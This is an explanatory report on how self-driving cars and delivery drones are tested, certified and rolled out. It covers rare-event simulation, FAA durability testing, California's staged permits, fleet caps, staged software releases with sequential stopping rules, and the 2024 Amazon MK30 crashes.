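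Running random drives would take too long. To estimate a one-in-a-million event to within about 10 per cent, engineers would need 100 million simulations. Norden and colleagues use a method called multilevel splitting, which works roughly as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary drives and rank them by danger.
2. Discard the safest half and replace them with copies of the more dangerous half.
3. Alter the copies slightly, for example by making another car brake earlier, in a way that respects how likely each variation is in real traffic.
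4. Repeat, using the new set of drives.

Each round reaches events about half as likely as the last, so twenty rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of simulations instead of 100 million. The method also estimates how likely the failures are, unlike searches that look for any crash, however improbable.

Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a motorway driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive, in simulation. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. Customers had already driven more than 10 million miles, which at that rate would have included about 8,000 failures, yet the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers may have prevented most of the crashes, or the simulated traffic may have been harsher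 than real traffic. It is hard to tell which without comparing the simulation with road data.

Even so, simulation is the only practical way to test every new version over very long distances. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as it had driven on public roads.

In replay testing, engineers run the new version of the controller on the recording of a real crash or near miss. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the other drivers would have reacted, so from that moment the engineers have to simulate them instead of using the recorded traffic.

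Replay can quickly show whether a repair works in the case that prompted it. But developers who keep adjusting the software until it passes the same recordings may fix those cases and leave the general fault. Norden and colleagues warn that a fixed set of test scenarios leads to such overfitting and to false confidence. Waymo's school-bus remedy presumably worked on the recorded violations, but regulators opened an inquiry into it after further violations. Engineers can reduce overfitting by varying the recorded scene, for example by placing the bus on a hill or half hidden by a van. They can also withhold some incidents from the people who write the repair.

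Closed-track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, with dummies in place of pedestrians. They are too slow to cover many situations, but they can expose errors in the simulator. If a simulated car stops in 30 metres and the real one needs 36, every simulated near miss at that speed is suspect.

### Flight testing a drone design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has made failure-free operation a formal test for small drones. A company that wants a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design, can use a procedure called durability and reliability testing. According to ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored study by three colleges, the procedure is for drones that fly no higher than 400 feet, stay away from open-air crowds, stay below a kinetic energy limit, and operate with at most 20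 aircraft per pilot.

The FAA sets out the test requirements for two delivery drones in its *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Amazon Logistics, Inc. MK27-2 Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) and *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Wing Aviation LLC; Hummingbird Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). Amazon's drone weighs up to 89 pounds, and the one from Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, weighs about 15. The companies must test the full range of distances, weights, speeds, temperatures, winds and routes for which they want approval, including the worst combinations, with as many aircraft per pilot as they plan to use. The test report must include every flight an aircraft makes after it starts the programme, so a company cannot leave out the bad ones. The aircraft may not receive more maintenance than the manual prescribes, and the flights may not depend on exceptional piloting.

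Four outcomes count as failures:

- loss of control
- loss of flight, which means that the drone cannot complete the flight as planned, and includes any collision
- loss of containment, when the drone leaves the area in which it is supposed to stay
- an emergency landing outside the company's recovery area

The FAA does not accept any percentage of such failures. If one occurs, the FAA decides how many hours of testing the company must repeat, based on how much of the design has to change, and it can reset the total to zero.

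The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, objected that a drone should not fail the test if it detects a problem and lands early in a safe place. The FAA replied that this part of the test measures the system's reliability, and that separate tests deal with the consequences of failure. Counting such landings as failures makes sense for a fleet. One drone landing in an empty field does no harm, but if a shared fault forces fifty to land on the same afternoon, some may have nowhere safe to land.

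The published criteria set no standard number of flight hours. The company and the FAA agree on one for each project, and the FAA requires fewer hours for farm work in the countryside than for deliveries in a city. By the rule of three, if a drone design flew 1,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate would be below 3 per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each flew five hours a day could still average up to 15 failures a day. The test flights can therefore rule out an unreliable design but not a rare flaw in a large fleet.

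The tests a company must run also depend on what it asks to do. Under both sets of criteria, it has to demonstrate that its drone can detect and avoid obstacles only if it wants approval for that ability. In 2025, two delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona. Thousands of incident-free flight hours on routes without cranes would not have revealed how a drone responds to one.

The company must also deliberately cause probable failures of a motor, the control link, satellite navigation and the control station, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its area after each one. Each test takes place at the most critical phase of flight, with the maximum number of aircraft per pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, pointed out that a pilot with 20 drones might have to intervene with several at once, for example because of interference with satellite signals.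 The FAA replied that the required reliability would depend on the planned operation. The published criteria do not specify whether one drone or all 20 must lose the signal in the test, although testing all 20 would be far more informative for a fleet.

The FAA relies largely on test flights of the whole aircraft to check its software. The company must test all software that can affect safety, record every change and log defects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested also requiring a structured development process for critical software, but the FAA considered this more detail than a low-risk aircraft needed. Testing the whole aircraft suits trained components, which engineers cannot check line by line. It is poor at finding faults with rare triggers, some of which engineers could find by reviewing how the conventional code was written.

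EASA also noted that long test programmes make later changes difficult. The update problem therefore affects drones too. In 2022 the FAA replied that its ordinary rules for changing a certified design applied and that it was still working out procedures for drones certified by flight hours.

The process has been slow. ASSURE followed several applicants for 23 months. The initial estimate for the whole process was 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. During that time the FAA changed how it set the number of flight hours, which disrupted budgets and test plans, and some applicants gave up. Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone with a type certificate in September 2022. Certification took four years and thousands of flights, according to Hogan Lovells' *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory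 certification*.

A proposed rule, Part 108, may make the procedure less important. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a type certificate. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, shortly before its deadline.

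### What checks on each machine catch

A controller that has passed all these tests can still fail on a machine with a loose camera. Khan and colleagues analysed disengagement reports and found that, where the cause was known, prediction accounted for about 24 per cent of disengagements, planning for 21 per cent and perception for 17 per cent. Most prediction and planning faults are probably in the shared software. A perception fault might come from the trained network, which every car has, or from one car's dirty lens. Hardware issues were among the five most common specific problems. These categories describe what went wrong but often don't identify the root cause, so they give only a rough idea of how many failures are specific to one machine.

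Companies look for such faults at several points in a machine's life.

| Check | When it happens | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity of production | During manufacture, through audits and samples | A supplier has changed the glass in a lens |
| End-of-line check | Before the machine leaves the factory | A worker has connected a brake sensor wrongly |
| Sensor calibration | At the factory and after repairs | A camera points one degree to the left |
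| Acceptance flight | Before a drone enters service | A motor overheats under load |
| Pre-flight or pre-trip check | Before each flight or shift | A battery has lost capacity |
| Version check | At start-up and after updates | A car has missed an update |

Conformity of production means that the machines leaving the factory match the design that the authorities approved or the manufacturer certified. European authorities approve a type of car and then check that the manufacturer can keep building it the same way. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. According to ASSURE, a drone company that uses the FAA's procedure needs both a type certificate and a production certificate.

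For drones, the FAA applies conformity rules only to the aircraft. It treats the control station and communication links as associated elements and approves either specific equipment or minimum specifications for them. This division is understandable, since a company may use ordinary computers and networks on the ground. But it means that factory checks cover the parts that differ from one aircraft to another and leave out equipment that many aircraft share.

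If a camera points one degree to the side and the controller does not account for it, a person 50 metres away will appear almost 90 centimetres from their true position. The controller could then place someone waiting on the pavement in the car's lane, or someone in the lane on the pavement. To calibrate the camera, technicians park the car in front of target boards at measured positions and calculate the camera's true angle from where the boards appear in the image. On the road, the car's software can compare the camera's data with the laser scanner's and raise an alarm if they disagree.

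A bad motor can be harder to notice because the drone's software compensates for it. If one motor produces too little thrust, the flight controller drives it harder to keep the aircraft level, and someone watching the acceptance flight sees a steady hover. The log shows the fault as higher current or temperature in that motor than in the others. A motor that starts out good can also wear out, so the FAA requires a list of parts whose failure could bring the drone down, with mandatory maintenance or a maximum service life for each.

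A missed update leaves an old fault in a few machines after the operator believes it has repaired them all. A car might be in a workshop with its battery disconnected when the new version goes out. If 0.5 per cent of the 3,067 cars in Waymo's school-bus recall had missed the correction, about 15 would have kept the flaw. A version check prevents this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed files with that of the approved release. If they differ, the car stays parked. The check should also cover maps and calibration data.

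A version check cannot show that the approved software is safe. In October 2025, it would have confirmed that Waymo's cars had the intended software, even though that software contained the school-bus flaw. Every car could also have had perfect cameras and brakes.

### Why a thousand passes are not a thousand proofs

Suppose a company drives each of 1,000 new cars towards the same dummy pedestrian on the same track, and all of them stop. If the cars are identical and the scene does not change, every car will do what the first one did, so the company learns only how the controller responds to that dummy. It cannot use the rule of three to conclude that the controller misses fewer than 3 pedestrians in 1,000, because the rule assumes independent trials.

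The formula for the spread of fleet failures gives a way to count the evidence. Correlation multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (N − 1)r, so N correlated results fix an average only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones would:

effective number of tests = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For 1,000 cars, the effective number is 1 if the correlation r is 1, about 10 if r is 0.1, and about 91 if r is 0.01. If every car passes, the company cannot estimate r from the test, because the estimate requires some variation in the results.

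The thousand passes do provide evidence about the hardware. If faults in individual cars are independent, the rule of three puts the share of cars with a fault serious enough to fail this test below 0.3 per cent, and the company can apply that figure to further cars from the same production line. To learn more about the controller, it would do better to test one car with 1,000 different pedestrians, in different clothes, light and weather. Even those results would be partly correlated, since a network that fails to detect one person in a dark coat at dusk will probably miss others.

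Tests of each machine provide information about the shared controller when the hardware varies enough to change the controller's input. Cameras differ slightly in focus, colour and angle even when all are within the permitted tolerance, and older cars may have an earlier generation of sensors. If a thousand cars are tested with the same dummy, the controller receives a thousand slightly different images of it. Those differences may be enough to make a controller that only just recognises the dummy fail some of the tests.

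To use this information, the company has to record more than whether each car stopped. Suppose each car needs 45 metres to stop, and the company records how far away the dummy is when the controller first identifies a person. If the distances lie between 78 and 82 metres, small differences in hardware hardly matter. If they range from 46 to 110 metres, every car still passes, but the controller is sensitive to differences that the factory considers harmless. A little dirt on the lens might then make some cars fail.

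If three of the 1,000 cars hit the dummy, engineers need to find out whether the fault is in those cars or in the shared controller. They can run the recordings from a failed car on the computer of a car that passed. If that computer also fails to detect the dummy, the original computer was probably not at fault, and the next step is to check the camera. If the camera is outside its tolerance, the car needs a repair. If it is within tolerance, the controller does not work reliably with hardware that the company accepts, and every car with a similar camera has the same problem.

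The checks can introduce a shared fault, because many machines pass through the same equipment. If a target board five metres from the cars is mounted nine centimetres too far to the left, every camera calibrated against it will be about one degree off. All the cars will pass, because the station checks them against the same board. A second station with separately measured boards would reveal the error.

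## Staged permission: limits on fleet size, place and conditions

Testing misses some rare faults. Regulators and operators can reduce the harm from such faults by limiting how many machines run the controller, where they run it and in what conditions. If a fleet is capped at 50 cars, a flaw they all share can disable at most 50, and a ban on driving in snow prevents failures caused by a flaw in handling snow. The usual approach is to start with tight limits and relax them as the operator gathers evidence that the controller is safe.

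### California's three phases

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's regulations covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers deployment, which means any driving on public roads outside a testing programme. A company that wants to run cars without drivers must go through three phases in order, with a separate permit for each.

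1. **Testing with a safety driver.** The company first tests its vehicles off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those it plans for. On the road, a trained employee or contractor sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately.
2. **Driverless testing.** To apply, the maker of a light vehicle needs 50,000 miles of automated driving with a safety driver, spread throughout the intended operating domain. Members of the public may ride, but the company may not charge them.
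3. **Deployment.** This requires another 50,000 miles, driven without anyone in the driver's seat.

Vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 miles in each phase. A company may drive up to 400,000 of those in other states if it files the reports that California would have required. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase.

Safety drivers protect against a common fault because they do not share the controller. If the same flaw appears in 20 test cars at once, 20 people can each respond. The second phase removes this protection, so it would make sense to keep the fleet small, but the rules do not require it. A driverless testing permit costs $3,600 for the first ten vehicles and $50 for each further ten, so a company could register 4,000 for $23,550. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, whether it registers ten cars or 4,000.

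Robotaxi companies must still meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The blog also reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge the new rules in court.

### The evidence a company files

To apply for deployment, a company submits its test mileage, the past year's crash reports, and records of certain braking events and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which the car cannot continue by itself, so someone has to retrieve or drive it.

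The company also describes its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The argument must cover cybersecurity, daily operations and the safety of the artificial intelligence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it because it can be lengthy and highly technical. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

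California used to collect reports of every disengagement, even precautionary ones, but the DMV decided that these gave little insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers made in response to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This definition fits a dead sensor well, but it is less clear whether it covers a trained network that runs normally and misreads a scene, which is how many shared flaws would first appear.

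Two items in the paperwork concern the fleet as a whole. The safety case may include the expected fleet size, and the company must state in its immobilisation reports whether several of its vehicles were stuck at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. Sixty cars stranded farther apart across a city would not meet that description, although the DMV could find the pattern from the times and coordinates in the reports.

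The DMV grants the permit if the company's testing convinces the agency that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define unreasonable risk. The standard also does not mention blocked roads, so a hundred stalled cars would matter under it only if they endangered someone, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

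### What the test miles can catch

Waymo's whole fleet covers 50,000 miles in less than an hour and a half. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails less than once every 17,000 miles or so. At that rate, a fleet of Waymo's size could still have up to 52 failures a day. California does not require the miles to be free of failures; it only requires the company to report certain kinds.

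The test miles do screen out controllers with frequent faults. The table shows how likely a flaw is to appear at least once in the 100,000 miles of the two testing phases, and how often it would cause failures in a fleet that drives 860,000 miles a day.

| Flaw causes one failure per | Chance that it appears in testing | Failures in the large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | Over 99.9 per cent | 86 a day |
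| 100,000 miles | 63 per cent | 9 a day |
| 1 million miles | 10 per cent | 6 a week |
| 10 million miles | 1 per cent | 1 every 12 days |

A company that finds a fault in the first row can repair it before many cars have it. The company will probably miss the faults in the last two rows until after deployment, when the fleet may be much larger. The mileage requirement only postpones the failures those faults cause.

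### Enlarging the operating domain

A company with a safety-driver permit may test on any public road in the state, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Companies may test or deploy driverless vehicles only within a specific operating domain. They must list the conditions in which the vehicles cannot drive reliably, such as certain weather or types of road, and certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. In addition, heavy trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses, which keeps them out of most residential streets.

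Once it has a deployment permit, a company needs approval for any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For each application, the company pays $3,275, files an updated safety case and completes at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. It may not deploy the change until the DMV approves it.

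Suppose a company that operates only by day wants to drive at night. It would send out test cars after dark, analyse the results and apply to the DMV for approval. If its perception network often missed people in dark clothes, the company would have a good chance of finding out while only the test cars were exposed. But the rules, which grant permission in stages, don't limit how many cars can use it. Once the DMV approves night driving, the company may send out its whole fleet on the first evening.

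### Changes that need no new permit

The list of seven changes omits two that matter a great deal for common faults. A company may increase its fleet from 50 cars to 5,000, and replace the driving software on all of them, without applying again. It must complete 25,000 test miles to add a new model of car, but none to install a new prediction network in every existing car. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses was released before these rules, but a new method of prediction is not in itself one of the seven changes.

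The DMV had originally proposed requiring companies to file a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its main elements. Commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that documenting every change would be a burden. The DMV dropped the requirement but kept the power to ask for the information. Companies state the software version when they apply to test, but the DMV acknowledges that versions change regularly and describes the number as only a marker in time.

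The companies have a point, because many updates are small and some repair dangerous faults. If every update needed 25,000 miles and an official's approval, cars would keep known flaws for longer. But because not every update needs them, the permit rests on tests of a controller that the company may have replaced several times. Testing permits expire after two years unless renewed, but deployment permits have no expiry date. A company with a deployment permit must keep filing quarterly reports, but it does not have to reapply just because its fleet and software have changed.

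The DMV can order a company to reduce its daily fleet in an area where problems arise, and it can suspend a permit immediately if the vehicles have automated functions that the company did not disclose. These powers limit the harm from a fault only after somebody has noticed it.

### Drone fleets under Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would set general rules for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. According to Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, the proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, at heights of up to 400 feet. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that operators have so far relied on case-by-case FAA exemptions, which have greatly limited commercial flights.

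The proposal offers two kinds of approval. An operating permit is quicker to get but limits fleet size. A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones under a permit, while the limit would be 25 for farm work, aerial surveying and public-interest work such as firefighting support. An operator that wants a larger fleet would need an operating certificate. The FAA would supervise certificate holders more closely and require them to have a safety management system, a standing procedure for finding hazards, deciding how serious they are, reducing them and checking whether the measures work.

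The permit caps the number of an operator's drones that can fail together. A certificate replaces that cap with a requirement on how the company is run. A good safety management system may find a shared flaw early, but if it does not, the certificate itself does not limit how many drones have the flaw.

Even the permit's cap limits only how many drones each operator flies, not how many run the same controller. If ten delivery companies bought the same model of drone and each flew 100, a bad update from the manufacturer could affect 1,000 aircraft without any company exceeding its limit. To directly limit how many drones a shared fault could affect, the FAA would have to cap the total number running one version of the software across all operators.

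The proposal also limits where drones may fly. PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight* describes categories of population density, each with its own restrictions, and a ban on flying over open-air gatherings. Category 5 is the densest. These limits reduce the harm on the ground when a shared fault brings drones down, though not the number that fall. If 100 drones lost power over farmland, they would probably hit far fewer people than over a city centre.

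Density also affects who must give way in the air. Ryan explains that some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except in the densest areas and near airports. Where the drone has to yield, it must detect the other aircraft, and a flaw in detection would affect every copy of the controller. The FAA reopened public comment on these two subjects for two weeks in early 2026.

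As of 3 December 2026, the caps are still proposals, and the final rule may change them. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December to publish it.

### Caps on the number of vehicles

The United States has no general limit on how many self-driving cars a company may run, but it does limit cars that lack the standard controls. A vehicle without a steering wheel or brake pedal, such as Zoox's robotaxi, may not meet federal safety standards written for human drivers, so its manufacturer needs an exemption from NHTSA. The law has long capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it.

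The exemption limit has little to do with faults shared across a fleet. Waymo could build up a fleet of almost 4,500 without an exemption because its cars have steering wheels and pedals, even though nobody uses them on a driverless trip. A company with as many cars and an equally good controller would exceed the limit if its cars had no steering wheels and it bought them all in one year. The limit also applies to each year separately, so a manufacturer that renewed its exemption for four years could put 10,000 cars on the road, all with the same controller.

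The European Union took a similar approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which allowed approval only in small series. For passenger cars, that means at most 1,500 a year of each type. A type is an approved vehicle design, so a company could double its allowance by installing the same controller in two types.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in 2026 after Baidu's cars froze in Wuhan, and it lifted the halt in July. A halt on new licences keeps a fleet from growing while officials investigate, but by itself it does not remove cars that already have licences, and those cars keep whatever flaw they share. A halt that covers every company also holds back competitors with different controllers, which may leave a city more dependent on the company that had the problem.

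### Which limits make a common failure smaller

A limit reduces the size of a correlated failure if it restricts how many copies of the controller can encounter the same trigger at once, but most existing limits restrict something else.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect on a common failure |
|---|---|---|
| California's test miles | Progress to the next phase | Catches frequent faults early, postpones rare ones |
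| Operating domain | Places and conditions | Avoids triggers outside the domain until it grows |
| Part 108 permit | Active drones per operator | Limits the size, unless operators share a controller |
| US exemption | Vehicles per manufacturer per year | Slows growth |
| EU small series | Vehicles per type per year | Slows growth |
| China's freeze | New licences | Stops growth for a time |

Slower growth still helps if the operator uses the time to find faults. If a flaw appears about once in ten million miles, a fleet that grows slowly will probably reveal it while there are fewer cars to recall. But a flaw triggered by a rare event, such as a citywide power cut, may stay hidden even if growth is spread over an extra year.

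The risk of blocked roads depends more on the number of cars in one district than on the national total, because the chance of a closure rises steeply as more cars stop on the same road. Two thousand robotaxis spread over ten cities are therefore much less likely to block a neighbourhood than the same number in one city. A national cap cannot prevent several hundred of them from gathering near a stadium.

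Cities may not know how many cars a company will deploy. Before testing driverless vehicles in California, a company must tell local authorities how many it will use, on which roads and at what hours. The notice required before deployment covers the roads and hours but not the number of vehicles, although the fleet is likely to be largest then.

California has one quick way to reduce the number of a fleet's cars in an area. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company a message that marks an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave or stay away. This can keep more cars from reaching a fire or a flooded street, but it cannot move cars that are already stuck.

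An operator could also limit its fleet to the number of cars that its remote assistance staff can support during an event like the San Francisco blackout. The California rules make companies describe how they set staffing levels, but don't require a minimum number of staff per car. If each of 800 cars needed help every ten minutes during a blackout, and each request took one minute, the operator would need at least 80 people answering requests continuously. With 40 people, it could support 400 cars, so it should keep the others off the road when a blackout begins.

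### The cost of staying small

Companies reply that small fleets gather evidence slowly. Waymo's cars each drive about 190 miles a day. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars would need about 40 years to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers. Waymo's present fleet could do it in 46 weeks. If the controller is safer than human drivers, keeping the fleet small also means that people will die in crashes that a larger fleet would have avoided.

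Keeping a fleet small prevents some failures while engineers fix a known fault. Suppose a flaw causes one failure per million miles, and engineers recognise the pattern after five failures, then need another 30 days to correct the flaw.

| Fleet | Time until the fifth failure | Failures during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | Almost 9 months | 0.6 | About 6 |
| Waymo's fleet | 6 days | 26 | About 31 |

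The small fleet has about 25 fewer failures, but its engineers learn of the flaw more than eight months later. If the operator expands the fleet in the meantime, every new car will have the flaw.

The objection is strong against a fixed cap and much weaker against one that rises with the evidence. After n miles without a failure of some serious kind, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n per mile. If the operator takes d days to detect and stop a new problem and the fleet drives m miles a day, then even at that upper limit the expected number of failures before action is:

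(3/n) × m × d

To keep this number at or below one, the fleet may drive at most n/3 miles during a detection delay. With a ten-day delay, a company that has completed California's 100,000 test miles without such a failure could drive about 3,300 miles a day, enough for 17 cars. After 10 million miles without one, it could have about 1,750 cars. If the fleet grew as fast as this rule allowed and had no serious failures, it would go from 17 cars to 1,750 in about four and a half months.

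Such a rule would also reward operators for noticing faults quickly, because halving the detection delay would double the permitted fleet. But it relies on the same assumptions as the rule of three. Real failures cluster, so a city would still need to limit how many cars gather in one place. After a major update, the operator could count only part of the earlier mileage towards the permitted fleet.

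## Releasing updates to part of the fleet first

Under California's rules, a company with a deployment permit may replace the driving software on every car it owns without applying again. It can still limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first and watching what happens before installing it on more. This is called a staged release, or canary release. The machines that get the new version early are the trial group, while the others keep the old version for the time being.

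### The steps of a release

An operator with a fleet of Waymo's size might proceed like this:

1. Freeze the new version and run the offline tests: simulation, replay and track tests.
2. Install it on about 20 cars with safety drivers.
3. Install it on 1 per cent of the fleet, then on 5 per cent, then on 25 per cent.
4. Install it on all the other cars, and keep the old version ready in case a fault appears later.

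Before each step, the operator decides how long the step will last, which events will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. If one of those events happens, the cars return to the old version. Engineers look for the fault, and the corrected software starts again at step 1.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for AI agents that modify their own software. It requires an explicit stopping condition and recommends recording both versions' digital fingerprints, the amount of exposure, any alerts and the reason for any return to the old version. It also bars the new version from changing itself during the trial, because engineers would then be monitoring a different version from the one they had tested. A fleet whose controller weights stay fixed between updates already meets that restriction.

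Engineers can save time in step 1 by choosing the order of the tests. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) proposes basing the order on the margins by which the old version passed. If the old version stopped 30 metres from a pedestrian in one test and half a metre away in another, the second test is more likely to expose a small deterioration, so engineers should run it first.

The table shows what the road stages could reveal if each lasted a week and the whole fleet drove 6 million miles a week. By the rule of three, a fault has a 95 per cent chance of appearing once the cars have driven far enough for it to cause three failures on average.

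| Cars with the new version | Miles that week | Rarest fault with a 95 per cent chance of having appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with safety drivers | 27,000 | 1 per 9,000 miles |
| 1 per cent, about 45 | 60,000 | 1 per 29,000 miles |
| 5 per cent, about 225 | 300,000 | 1 per 130,000 miles |
| 25 per cent, about 1,120 | 1.5 million | 1 per 630,000 miles |

A fault that occurs once per 10 million miles has only a 17 per cent chance of appearing during these four weeks.

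### What operators have published

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version or expands the operating domain. Its staff then weigh the results of several kinds of test together instead of relying on one score. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of those tests. Engineers run the candidate version through a set of simulated conflicts and compare the total collisions and serious injuries with limits set beforehand. They also check the simulator by repeating some of the scenes on a track with the same software.

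*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) quotes a Waymo statement that every software change goes through simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. An outsider would need more detail to judge a staged release, especially the size of each trial group, the length of each stage and the rule for stopping the release.

According to recall reports, Waymo took about four weeks to broadly deploy the update with the school-bus flaw and twelve days to deliver the correction. Those intervals could reflect a staged release, or each car may simply have received the update when it next returned to its depot.

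Amazon has published more about its tests than about its releases. By early 2025, its MK30 delivery drone had made 5,166 test flights, totalling 1,300 hours. Engineers stopped a motor in flight, disabled the main flight computer to check that the backup took over, and flew a helicopter at the drone. This is a serious programme for finding common faults, but Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that rate, its drones would make 5,166 flights about every five and a half minutes.

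### How soon a new fault shows itself

Suppose the operator gives an update to 5 per cent of the fleet. The trial group then drives 300,000 miles a week.

| New fault occurs once per | Expected failures in a week, trial group | Expected failures in a week, whole fleet | Chance that the trial reveals it in a week | Time for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 3 | 60 | 95 per cent | 1 week |
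| 1 million miles | 0.3 | 6 | 26 per cent | 10 weeks |
| 10 million miles | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3 per cent | 100 weeks |

The trial works very well for the first fault, resulting in about three failures in a week instead of 60. For the third fault, the operator would have to hold the update back for almost two years, and would have written several newer versions by then.

A small trial group must drive as many miles as the whole fleet to reveal a fault, so it takes longer, but it has fewer failures while the operator responds. With the fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles, the whole fleet would have its first failure after about three hours on average, and the trial group after a little over two days. If the operator then needs two days to recognise the failure and stop the release, the whole fleet will have about 17 more failures in that time, and the trial group about one.

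The benefit of a staged release depends on how long failures take to detect. An operator that could stop every car within a minute of the first failure would gain little from a small trial group, except against faults that affect many machines at once. But if the operator learns of a failure only when a school district sends a letter three weeks later, a one-week stage will end too early to catch it.

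### Deciding when to stop

The operator can stop the release at the first serious event and investigate. Milder events also happen with the old version, so the operator needs to compare how often they happen with each version.

Suppose cars with the old version brake hard once per 10,000 miles. A trial group that drives 300,000 miles a week would have about 30 such events a week even if the update changed nothing, and a count anywhere from 20 to 41 would be unremarkable. If the new version brakes hard 20 per cent more often, the expected count is 36, well within that range. The operator would need between five and six weeks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. It would usually detect a doubling of the rate within a few days.

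Engineers will want to check the results every day, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If they apply a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. Sequential tests avoid this by setting a threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate within the chosen limit, however often engineers check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a system at Netflix that uses such tests to monitor each trial continuously and stop it automatically if it detects a regression.

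A simple version for a fleet uses only the order in which events happen. If both versions are equally safe and the trial group drives 5 per cent of the miles, each new event has a 5 per cent chance of involving a trial car. If the new version is ten times as dangerous, that chance is about 34 per cent. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every event:

event in the trial group: multiply the score by 0.345 / 0.05 ≈ 6.9

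event in the rest of the fleet: multiply the score by 0.655 / 0.95 ≈ 0.69

The operator stops the release if the score reaches 20. If the versions are equally safe, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 20, however long the trial runs. If the first two events both involve trial cars, the score is about 48, so the release stops.

The calculation assumes that events are independent, but a single set of roadworks can affect several cars in a day. Two trial cars at the same closed lane would be enough to stop a release. An operator could count each set of roadworks once, or accept the occasional false alarm, since it would only delay the release.

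Netflix also has an easier task than a robotaxi company. Its customers start films so often that an increase in errors shows up quickly, and a film that fails to play hurts nobody. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged releases mostly concerns ordinary software, and that few people have formally studied how to stage releases of trained models when conditions are changing.

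### Two drones at Pendleton

Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed on 16 December 2024 while the company was testing an update at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house shortly before 10 am, flew back to its asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers, fell and was wrecked. Four minutes later the second drone did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

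The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported that false readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the ground, led the software to treat the drones as having landed. The software then shut down the motors, as it is meant to do after landing. The public record does not establish whether a trained model or conventional code interpreted the readings.

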